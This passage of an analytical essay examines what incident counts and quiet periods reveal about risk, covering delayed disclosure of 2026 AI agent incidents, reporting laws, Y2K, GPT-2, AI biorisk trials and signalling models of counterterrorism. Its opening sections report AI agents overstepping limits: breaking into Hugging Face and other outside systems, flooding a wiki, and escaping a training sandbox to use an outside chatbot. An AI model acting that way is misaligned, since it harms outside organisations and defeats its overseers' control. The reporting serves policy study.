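| OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki | May 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers; OpenAI already knew |
| An OpenAI agent reached the Australian portal | 18 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | OpenAI, on 11 August |
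| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI named its own agents on 21 July |
| Agents exceeded their limits in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | August 2026 | The institute |
| Meta's Muse Spark reached an outside system during an evaluation | July 2026 | August 2026 | — |

The case with the shortest delay had an alert victim with its own reasons to speak. The delay was about four months for the wiki, which had almost no visitors. OpenAI took eleven months to publish the October 2025 case, although it involved nothing worse than an uploaded file. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admits that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited to combine several cases in one report.

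Few of these incidents did much known harm. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, and Gemini stopped each intrusion once it identified the target as real. Several would therefore not count as incidents under the OECD's definition.

The incidents were also not independent of one another. The Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark cases all arose in evaluations involving the same testing firm, Irregular. When several developers rely on one tester, a single weakness in its arrangements can cause several incidents, and a single discovery can lead everyone to look for more. The rise in disclosures after July is therefore partly due to people starting to search. Of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, 17 became public in July, August or September 2026, but only three of the 22 are dated to those months, with another three dated only to 2026. Disclosures peaked in September,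 but more of the incidents are dated to May than to any other month.

A chart by date of event would also make August look quiet, perhaps misleadingly. Bouke stopped searching on 26 September, so an August incident with a typical reporting delay would not yet have been public.

Later reports have mostly raised the counts. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes how OpenAI found, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, that the attack had affected more outside organisations than first reported. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may turn out to be minor or duplicates, but they give some idea of how much remained to be investigated when the public list contained about two dozen cases.

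Some evidence suggests that detection has improved. On 20 September an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. California acknowledges in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes, though the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had taken nearly eight weeks to detect the Australian intrusion.

### What a reader could have known on 30 June

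Bouke dates ten of the incidents to April, May or June 2026. By the end of June, only one of the ten was public, a case in which agents in training had reached a public registry of software packages. (Bouke counts the Hugging Face incident from May, when its early stages began. Counting it from the break-in itself would make the figure one in nine.) The ten incidents took a median of three months to become public.

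By 30 June, Claude and Gemini had each broken into another organisation, the wiki had filled with agents' messages, and an agent had reached the Australian portal on 18 June. A careful reader that day would have known that agents sometimes overstepped their limits in tests, but would probably have believed that no laboratory's agents had broken into another organisation. A politician could have said so in public without any fact-checker objecting.

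Insurers have long dealt with delayed reports. On 31 December, a car insurer knows that some drivers who had accidents that year have not yet filed claims. It calls these losses "incurred but not reported" and sets money aside for them. The simplest estimate uses past delays. If the insurer has usually received 80% of a year's claims by the end of December, it divides the number of claims so far by 0.8 to estimate the year's total.

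For June 2026, this method would multiply the count by ten, because one incident in ten was public. The multiplier is unreliable, since it rests on ten cases and leaves out any that were disclosed after Bouke's search. Nobody could have calculated it in June, because the delays were unknown until the disclosures of July to September. Researchers can still use it for later periods, though companies may now report faster.

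The simple method always gives an estimate of zero when nothing has been reported, because it divides the reported count. For a young class of business with few claims, actuaries often use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method instead. They estimate how many claims to expect from the exposure, then add the share of those that normally arrives later to the claims already reported. If an observer expected three incidents in a quarter, and people usually hear of 10% by the end of it, the estimate after a quarter without reports is still 2.7 incidents.

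If the rate at which incidents occur is known, the absence of reports doesn't change the estimate of 2.7 unreported incidents. This is because the numbers of reported and unreported incidents are statistically independent when incidents arrive as a Poisson process and each has the same chance of being reported. Someone who is unsure of the rate should lower it a little, and the estimate with it, but a reporting probability of 0.1 doesn't justify lowering it by much.

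For this reason, a company or minister who cites a clean record should say how long ago the period it covers ended. By December 2026, there has been time for evidence to emerge of incidents in the first half of 2025, but hardly any time for evidence of incidents in November 2026.

### What the law requires companies to report

By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026). The Chinese rule it describes concerns illegal content, which has little to do with agents that escape from a test.

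California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state enacted in September 2025. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law covers

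- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if somebody dies or is injured as a result;
- loss of control of a model, again if it causes death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
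- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

Pho (2026) reported on 9 September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the state did not think the attack on Hugging Face met the threshold for a critical safety incident. Nobody had reported any injuries. California could therefore have announced, correctly under the law, that no critical safety incident took place in July 2026, even though hundreds of agents broke into another company that month.

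Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that none of the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would cover such events. He wanted legislators to expand them so that the public would learn of the next incident whichever company caused it. OpenAI had already proposed something similar in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit that description, but the wiki incident probably does not, because anyone could edit the wiki and its contents were public.

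New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it added nothing to the public record in 2026. Illinois has also taken up California's approach, in SB 315. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) writes that both states followed SB 53, and argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

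The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to regulators, though Wei and Heim noted that the duty they cite had not yet been implemented. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept more detailed terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, then an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users and outside parties a clear way to report them. Such a reporting channel would help in cases like DSEwiki, where the people best placed to notice a problem have no connection with the developer.

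All these rules mainly improve what governments know. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. One good reason for secrecy is that a detailed report might show other people how to repeat an attack. But a voter who has heard of no incidents cannot tell whether the regulator has received many reports, and would have to rely on the regulator to say how many there were and how serious the incidents were.

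Where no law requires companies to report incidents, they decide for themselves whether to do so. Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. OpenAI published a voluntary one, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026. Any employee may flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines as six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed date for complex ones. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been in the last group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

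A complex investigation can't always finish on schedule, especially when it involves another company's systems, but under this arrangement the public may hear about small failures sooner than large ones. A month without reports would therefore be better evidence that there had been no minor trouble than that there had been no disaster. A short first notice, like the one the EU code requires, would largely solve this problem, because a company could announce that something serious had happened before it understood how.

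### Why a rising count does not settle the matter either

The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) call these figures severe underestimates. They blame commercial disincentives to report and the high thresholds in laws such as SB 53.

They may be right about the level, but the trend is a separate matter. The number of reported incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often that use leads to an incident, and how often an incident gets reported. The count grew by a factor of 2.4 between 2023 and 2025, but that alone doesn't show whether AI became safer to use. If use tripled and reporting stayed the same, each use became safer. But if use stayed the same and the press became twice as likely to report an incident, each use became about 20%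 more dangerous.

A safeguard can even increase the number of reported incidents. Suppose that 100 incidents occur each year and the public hears of 20. A new monitoring system then prevents half of all incidents and makes 80% of the rest public. Incidents fall to 50 a year, but the public now hears of 40, twice as many as before.

Press attention directly affects incident databases because many of their entries start with news reports. In July 2026 the OECD's incident monitor added *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry about users who had lost files and whole databases. An AI system used a press article to write the explanation of why the case counted as an incident. If no journalist had written about the loss, it would not have entered the monitor in this way. As journalists take more interest in AI, such a monitor will find more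 incidents even if no more occur.

Other databases depend on volunteers. Wei and Heim describe three, including the AI Incident Database, whose leading contributors come mostly from civil society groups rather than the companies with first-hand knowledge. They consider these databases a good first step but find that they often lack the details others would need to learn from an incident.

The databases also count different things. Defensible figures for 2026 include about 20 (Bouke's agents that exceeded their authority, with a primary source for each), more than 80 (losses of control at OpenAI alone, as California alleges) and tens of thousands (the security incidents under investigation in September). OpenAI warned that its six September reports described individual instances and did not show how often its models misbehaved, and the same warning applies to most of these figures. A single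 entry is enough to establish that a kind of failure happens and to end a clean record. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to count the uses as well as the failures, and look equally hard for failures in every period.

### How aviation gets people to report

Aviation has tried to make people more likely to report problems. In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Wei and Heim call the gold standard among voluntary systems not run by the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration handed the system over to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability, so a pilot who admits to a mistake has less to fear.

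The separation also helps because a safety regulator that receives many incident reports may look as if it has failed, which gives it a motive not to ask for them. NASA doesn't have that motive, because its reputation doesn't depend on how few mistakes pilots make.

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine industries and found that they rarely both help people learn from incidents and hold someone responsible for them. The two aims need opposite designs, because people who expect a fine will keep quiet. Aviation deals with this by running several systems, some under regulators and some not.

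AI companies currently face the conflict without such a division. OpenAI told California's investigators of more than 80 incidents, and the figure became a central allegation in a lawsuit that seeks penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation. Voluntary disclosure had not been enough, since the public might never have learned of the figure without the investigation. But other developers' lawyers will have noticed the lawsuit, and forced disclosure may make companies less willing to volunteer information in future. The state also believes OpenAI still revealed too little. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. An equivalent of NASA's role, with protection for engineers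 who report what their agents did, would ease the conflict, provided that the law still required companies to report serious incidents to a regulator.

The comparison is imperfect because a pilot usually knows when something has gone wrong in the cockpit, whereas for 54 days apparently nobody at OpenAI could have filed a report about the Australian portal. Knowledge of AI incidents is also spread among developers, testers, business customers and the owners of websites that agents visit. Wei and Heim see a closer parallel in pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres feed information into a network of reporting systems.

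Confidential reports are no better than the AI databases at measuring how often things go wrong. If fewer arrive this year, there may have been fewer mistakes, or pilots may have reported fewer of them. A record free of fatal airline crashes is far more trustworthy, because people would notice the loss of an airliner full of passengers.

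## Does a clean record show that the danger was exaggerated?

Sceptics often conclude from a clean record that there was never much to fear, rather than that safety measures worked. The arithmetic in the earlier sections applies to this claim too, and supports it more than safety officials might like.

Suppose that a threat has a 50% chance of being real and that a safeguard, independently, has a 50% chance of working, meaning that it would stop 90% of any incidents. If the threat is real, we should expect three incidents over the period without a working safeguard and 0.3 with one. If the threat is absent, no incidents can occur, whether or not the safeguard works.

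| Threat | Safeguard | Chance of a clean record | Belief before | Belief after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Works | 74% | 25% | 26.5% |
| Real | Does not work | 5% | 25% | 1.8% |
| Absent | Works | 100% | 25% | 35.8% |
| Absent | Does not work | 100% | 25% | 35.8% |

A clean record raises belief that the safeguard works from 50% to 62%, so its makers can claim some support. But it lowers belief that the threat was real by more, from 50% to 28%. Officials usually want to claim that the threat was real and that they held it off, and belief that both are true barely moves, from 25% to 27%.

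A longer clean record makes it less likely that safeguards were holding off a real threat. After four such periods without an incident, the probability drops to 13%, because a safeguard that lets through one incident in ten would probably have let one through by then.

These results depend heavily on how likely the observer thought the threat was to begin with. If an observer has good independent reasons to think there is a 90% chance that the threat is real, the probability that a real threat was held off rises from 45% to 73% after one clean period. If the observer starts at 10%, the same record lowers that probability from 5% to 4%. Voters face the same ambiguity when no attack comes. Resolving it requires estimating the threat from evidence other than the record.

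### The millennium bug

*The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) tells a parable about a German town that hired rat preventers at great expense just before the year 1000. No rats appeared, and the town's leaders complained that they had paid for nothing. People who prepare successfully for a danger also remove the evidence that they needed to, which is known as the preparedness paradox.

Arthur was writing about Y2K, or the millennium bug. To save storage space, programmers had long written years with two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put American spending on repairs at about $100 billion. It cited worldwide figures ranging from $320 billion, from the market research firm IDC, to $500 billion, from a *Newsweek* journalist. Essential services kept running when the date changed, and many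 people concluded that the money had been wasted.

Some systems did fail. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists reports of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries and of a stopped pumping station that cut off Istanbul's oil supply. In the most serious British failure, software used by nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair. Most other failures were trivial, such as a video shop's bill of $91,250 for a film rented for 100 years.

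The economist John Quiggin predicted in 1999 that Y2K would do little harm. He thought the best evidence came from those who had prepared least. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) recounts that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and that Italians worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem. A British advisory body told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country suffered serious disruption. Small firms and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems.

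Quiggin also used evidence available before 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he argued, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. He concluded that organisations should have repaired their critical systems and fixed the rest only when they broke.

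Engineers reply that Italy did prepare for Y2K. Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, cites figures that put Italian spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion. That was about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had. Italy also benefited from other countries' work. Suppliers had corrected products they sold everywhere, and new tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. According to the Senate committee, many countries and organisations simply set their computers' clocks back.

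Quiggin answers that if latecomers could piggyback on others' work, Australia should have done so instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. That is a fair criticism of Australian policy, but it doesn't show that the danger was small. If every country had waited, nobody would have paid for the tools that let latecomers spend less.

Tests done before 2000 are better evidence of whether the danger was real than the lack of serious trouble afterwards. In mid-1998 a Swedish utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When the carmaker Chrysler did the same at an assembly plant, the security system failed and nobody could get in or out. These tests showed that the danger was real in both places, regardless of what happened later in Italy.

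Tests also showed where people had exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment, to fail. By the end of 1999, testing had reduced the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Fear of these chips was behind many of the most alarming forecasts. The Senate committee reported the lower figure but still judged that the whole Y2K effort was justified.

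Stephen Horn, the Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on the Y2K problem, thought private spending showed that the threat was serious. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), he argued that boards of directors would not have let companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars on unnecessary work. Quiggin argued that managers had a reason to overspend. A manager who skipped the checks risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while one who overspent risked almost nothing, because people could always credit the spending for the lack of trouble. Heavy spending is therefore weak evidence of a serious threat, especially since official guidance to one organisation that Quiggin helped to run covered even its microwave ovens.

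Y2K was most likely several dangers of very different sizes. Engineers prevented real failures in accounting, medical and control systems, while other people spent a great deal on equipment that would have worked anyway. Nobody knows how much of the work was necessary, because governments never seriously evaluated it. Australia's official account was 17 pages long. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

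### GPT-2

OpenAI faced a small version of this dispute in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

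Supporters could say that the delay gave researchers time to study the risks and build detectors, while critics could say that the model was never dangerous. The record from February to November fits both accounts, but the period after November is more informative because OpenAI had removed the safeguard by then. No major disinformation campaign since then is publicly known to have relied on GPT-2. This favours the critics, although machine-written text is hard to trace and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. GPT-2 was also far weaker than today's models, so its record cannot show that later warnings were equally mistaken.

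### Estimating the threat from biological misuse

When the feared harm is an epidemic, researchers cannot remove the safeguard to see what happens. They can instead ask how often people have attempted biological attacks, what stopped them, and whether AI removes that obstacle.

Successful biological attacks are "exceedingly rare", according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The best-known American case, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Biosecurity experts often cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but its 1995 attack on Tokyo's trains used sarin, a chemical weapon. That attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

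If we assume, for illustration, that without AI there would be one deadly biological attack every 25 years on average, the chance of three years without one is 89%. If chatbots had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 79%. The clean record of the past three years is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI has doubled the danger. It is better evidence against larger claims, since a tenfold increase would have left only a 30% chance of three years without an attack. A short period without attacks can therefore be used to test predictions of disaster within a year or two, but not warnings of a modest increase in risk.

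The past rarity of biological attacks is reassuring only if its causes persist. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. If motive is scarcer than means, better chatbots will change little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that one of them will eventually act if AI makes killing millions easy. University of Cambridge research, reported by the Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had already used ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, in some cases to design explosive devices.

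An experiment can test whether chatbots supply the missing skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The trial therefore measured the threat without that safeguard.

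Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that this result is very uncertain, which makes it weaker evidence that the danger was exaggerated than it appears. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

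A failure to detect an effect can be weighed the same way as a clean record. A trial of this size would find no significant difference 64% of the time if chatbots doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so for someone undecided between the two, a non-significant result alone should raise the probability of no effect from 50% to only about 60%.

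The trial's other results suggest that chatbots helped modestly. In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and more people reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, even the upper limit is hard to reconcile with the idea that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices the skills of a virologist. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

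### Does the reassurance still hold?

Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants were novices with four hours of training in how to use chatbots, and the models are now more than a year old. If the chatbots helped so little because the participants lacked manual skill, better models might not change that. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, which developers can correct.

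Novices may also have failed to use the models well. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of practical virology, leading experts scored 22% on average and novices with chatbots scored 28%, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. A person who let the model make more of the decisions might have done better.

Developers' statements about their own models have become less reassuring. In June 2025, just before the trial began, OpenAI said it expected its next models to be able to give meaningful help to novices with some relevant training (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). A year later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not yet provide the expertise needed for a novel biological or chemical weapon. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models,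 and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That danger differs from the one in the trial because such attackers already have laboratories and trained staff.

Anthropic also identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company could not tell whether anyone involved intended harm, so the figure doesn't measure how common real threats are. The people in its published case studies were working scientists, which suggests that novices may be the wrong group to watch.

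Other recent evidence is less alarming. In November 2026 the developer Reflection published a trial in which novices used either its new model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But it also mentions a small sample and a significant outlier, which would normally justify saying only that the result was inconclusive.

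Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make perhaps the strongest general case that people overstate the dangers of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, whose effects took decades because people and institutions had to learn to use them. They doubt that test scores predict performance in real work, and would place most defences against misuse outside the model, much as email filters stop phishing whoever wrote the message. The laboratory trial supports their doubt about test scores. In a separate study of computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the trial found no comparable gain in laboratory work.

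Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against rare catastrophes, because slow adoption across an economy offers little protection if a single capable group adopts early. Outside defences may also weaken as models improve. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading such screening. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is another test result, which may not reflect what AI agents can do in practice.

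A new laboratory trial with current models would do more to settle the dispute than several years without reported incidents. Reflection says that it is in the early stages of such trials for more capable models. The size of the trial will matter as much as the choice of model. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need at least 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as in the 2025 trial.

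## What can voters learn when no attack comes?

Voters cannot run a trial to measure how serious a terrorist threat is, and much of the relevant intelligence is secret, but they can see how their government responds. If ministers put soldiers in railway stations, voters may infer that the intelligence was alarming, or they may suspect that the ministers fear being blamed if an attack happens. Economists and political scientists use signalling models to work out how much voters can learn from such measures and from a period without attacks afterwards.

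### How a signalling model works

A signalling model is a game in which an informed party acts and an uninformed party draws conclusions from the action. The informed party's type is what it knows or what it is like. Suppose a government knows whether the threat of terrorism is high or low. These are its two types, and it can choose mild measures, such as ordinary policing, or heavy ones, such as soldiers in stations. Voters don't know the type, but they start with a belief, called a prior, that there is a 30% chance the threat is high. When they see which measures the government takes, they revise that belief using Bayes' rule, the formula used in the earlier calculations about quiet years.

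Game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by acting differently and the voters are right about how each type behaves. There are three kinds:

- In a separating equilibrium the types act differently. If governments take heavy measures only when the threat is high, the soldiers in the station tell voters everything.
- In a pooling equilibrium the types act alike, so voters learn nothing from the action.
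- In a hybrid equilibrium the types partly mix. If governments always take heavy measures under a high threat and sometimes under a low one, the soldiers make a high threat more likely without proving it.

Which of these occurs depends on how hard it is to pretend. Anyone can claim anything, as Kydd and Walter point out about terrorists in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006). A threat alone to kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States withdrew from Saudi Arabia might have caused concern, but it would not have had the same effect as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Weak groups find it hard to make credible threats, so they have to show how far they will go.

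A signal is credible if it costs the wrong type more than it gains:

cost to the right type < gain from being believed < cost to the wrong type.

If the gain is larger than both costs, the wrong type will imitate the right one, and the signal will lose some or all of its meaning.

In an invented example of the government's choice, heavy measures do the country 5 units of harm through spending and lost liberty, and an attack does 20. Under a high threat, the probability of an attack during one term of office is 0.5 with mild measures and 0.1 with heavy ones. Under a low threat, it is 0.02 with either. Heavy measures against a high threat therefore prevent 0.4 × 20 = 8 units of expected harm, which is more than the 5 they cause. Against a low threat, they cause the same 5 units of harm without making an attack less likely.

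Suppose also that a government gains if voters believe the threat is high, perhaps because they then forgive its other failings. The gain is proportional to the probability voters assign to a high threat, and the government receives it when it announces the measures. There are then three cases.

If the full gain is 3 units, no government will waste 5 units to obtain it. Only governments that face a high threat take heavy measures, so voters can trust those measures as a sign of a high threat.

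If the full gain is 10, a government that faces a low threat is tempted to pretend. But if all such governments did so, voters would see heavy measures everywhere, their belief would stay at 30%, and the pretence would bring in only 3 units for a cost of 5. In equilibrium, three in seven of the low-threat governments pretend. Voters who see heavy measures then put the chance of a high threat at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 50%,

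which makes the gain exactly 5, so pretending is worth neither more nor less than it costs.

If a government would gain 20 units from voters being certain it is threatened, it gains 6 units even when they put the chance at only 30%. Every government then takes heavy measures, so voters learn nothing from them. Voters learn less from a government's precautions when it has more to gain by seeming threatened.

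### What the quiet adds

Voters also see whether an attack happens. If every government takes heavy measures, a term without an attack changes the probability of a high threat from 30% to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 28%.

If every government takes mild measures, perhaps because the courts forbid anything more, the same quiet term changes it to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 18%.

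| How governments behave | Belief in a high threat once voters see the measures | After a quiet term | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take mild measures | 30% | 18% | 91% |
| All take heavy measures | 30% | 28% | 68% |
| Three in seven low-threat governments pretend, and voters see heavy measures | 50% | 48% | 83% |
| Only high-threat governments take heavy measures, and voters see them | 100% | 100% | 100% |

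When no attack comes, voters learn less about the threat under heavy measures than under mild ones, because heavy measures make an attack unlikely even when the threat is high. The difference grows with time. If the threat stays the same through four terms (sixteen years) without an attack, the probability that it is high falls to about 3% under mild measures but only to 23% under heavy ones, so voters may still not know whether the heavy measures were needed.

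Heavy measures also make an attack less informative. An attack under mild measures almost proves that the threat was high, but under heavy measures there is a greater chance that the threat was low and the attack was rare bad luck.

At an election, voters have to decide whether the government was right to impose the measures. In this example, it was right only if the threat was high. Voters who see every government take heavy measures can put the chance of a high threat at no more than 28% after a quiet term. But a government that knew the threat was high would have taken the same measures, and its term would most likely have been quiet too. Voters who punish governments for overreacting will therefore sometimes remove one that saved them from an attack.

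### Arce's model of the voter's problem

In a democracy, elections can act as a referendum on politicians' counterterror policy, and the government knows more than the public about the nature of the threat. Arce (2020), in *On the Calculus of Counterterror Policy*, builds a hybrid signalling model on these two facts. He explains policy partly by how well it works against terrorists and partly by other considerations, such as how much a failure would hurt the government at the polls. The model's equilibria reflect how hard it is for voters to judge whether a policy was appropriate when no terrorism has occurred.

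The third row of the table shows one way this difficulty can arise. Seeing heavy measures raises the voters' belief from 30% to 50%, and the quiet term that follows lowers it only to 48%. Voters then think it almost equally likely that the government answered a real threat or acted for show, and more quiet will take a long time to settle the question.

Voters may be unsure of a government's competence as well as of the threat. In *Terrorism prevention with reelection concerns and valence competition* (Garro, 2019), politicians differ in "valence", a general quality that all voters want. Voters can see whether a politician declares a state of emergency, but not how much effort the politician puts into prevention. In equilibrium, politicians with lower valence put in less effort and sometimes declare an emergency when there is no threat. Voters can therefore learn something about a politician's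 valence from both emergencies and attacks.

Garro also finds that when voters know more about a politician's quality, they choose better politicians, but unwarranted emergencies become more common and, under some conditions, so do attacks.

### The same silence under different parties

Voters may also wonder whether a government likes heavy measures for their own sake. *The Partisan Politics of Counterterrorism* (Di Lonardo, 2019) models an incumbent who either weighs security against liberty as the voter does or has a bias. Whatever the threat, a biased right-wing incumbent (a hawk) takes aggressive measures and a biased left-wing incumbent (a dove) takes moderate ones. The voter sees the policy and whether an attack occurred, then chooses between the incumbent and a challenger from the other party, who may also be biased.

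A quiet term after aggressive measures counts against a right-wing incumbent because it suggests that the threat was low, and an unbiased politician would not have been aggressive against a low threat. An attack suggests that the threat was real and the measures justified. Di Lonardo shows that the voter is therefore less convinced that the incumbent is a hawk after an attack than after a quiet term. If the incumbent took moderate measures, the voter knows that she isn't a hawk and re-elects her even after an attack.

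The costs and attack probabilities from the earlier example can be put into this model. Let the chance of a high threat be 65%, and let each party's politician be equally likely to be biased or unbiased. An unbiased incumbent takes heavy measures only when the threat is high. When the voter sees a right-wing incumbent take heavy measures, the probability that she is a hawk rises from 50% to 61%. A quiet term leaves it at 61%, while an attack lowers it to 53%. The voter then compares the expected costs of the next term:

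| | Expected cost of the next term |
|---|---|
| Re-elect her after a quiet term | 5.76 |
| Re-elect her after an attack | 5.61 |
| Elect the challenger | 5.67 |

Rational voters can remove a politician from office when no attack follows her measures, even though they would have re-elected her after an attack.

With these numbers, the effect occurs only if the chance of a high threat is between about 64% and 67%. Above that range, the voter re-elects her whether or not an attack follows, because even a hawk is better than the risk of a dove. Below it, the voter removes her for taking aggressive measures, again regardless of whether an attack follows. The effect also requires that she not value holding office too much. If she does, an unbiased right-wing incumbent may choose moderate measures even against a high threat, to prove that she isn't a hawk. Anyone who takes aggressive measures is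 then certainly a hawk, so the voter's mind won't change whether or not there is an attack.

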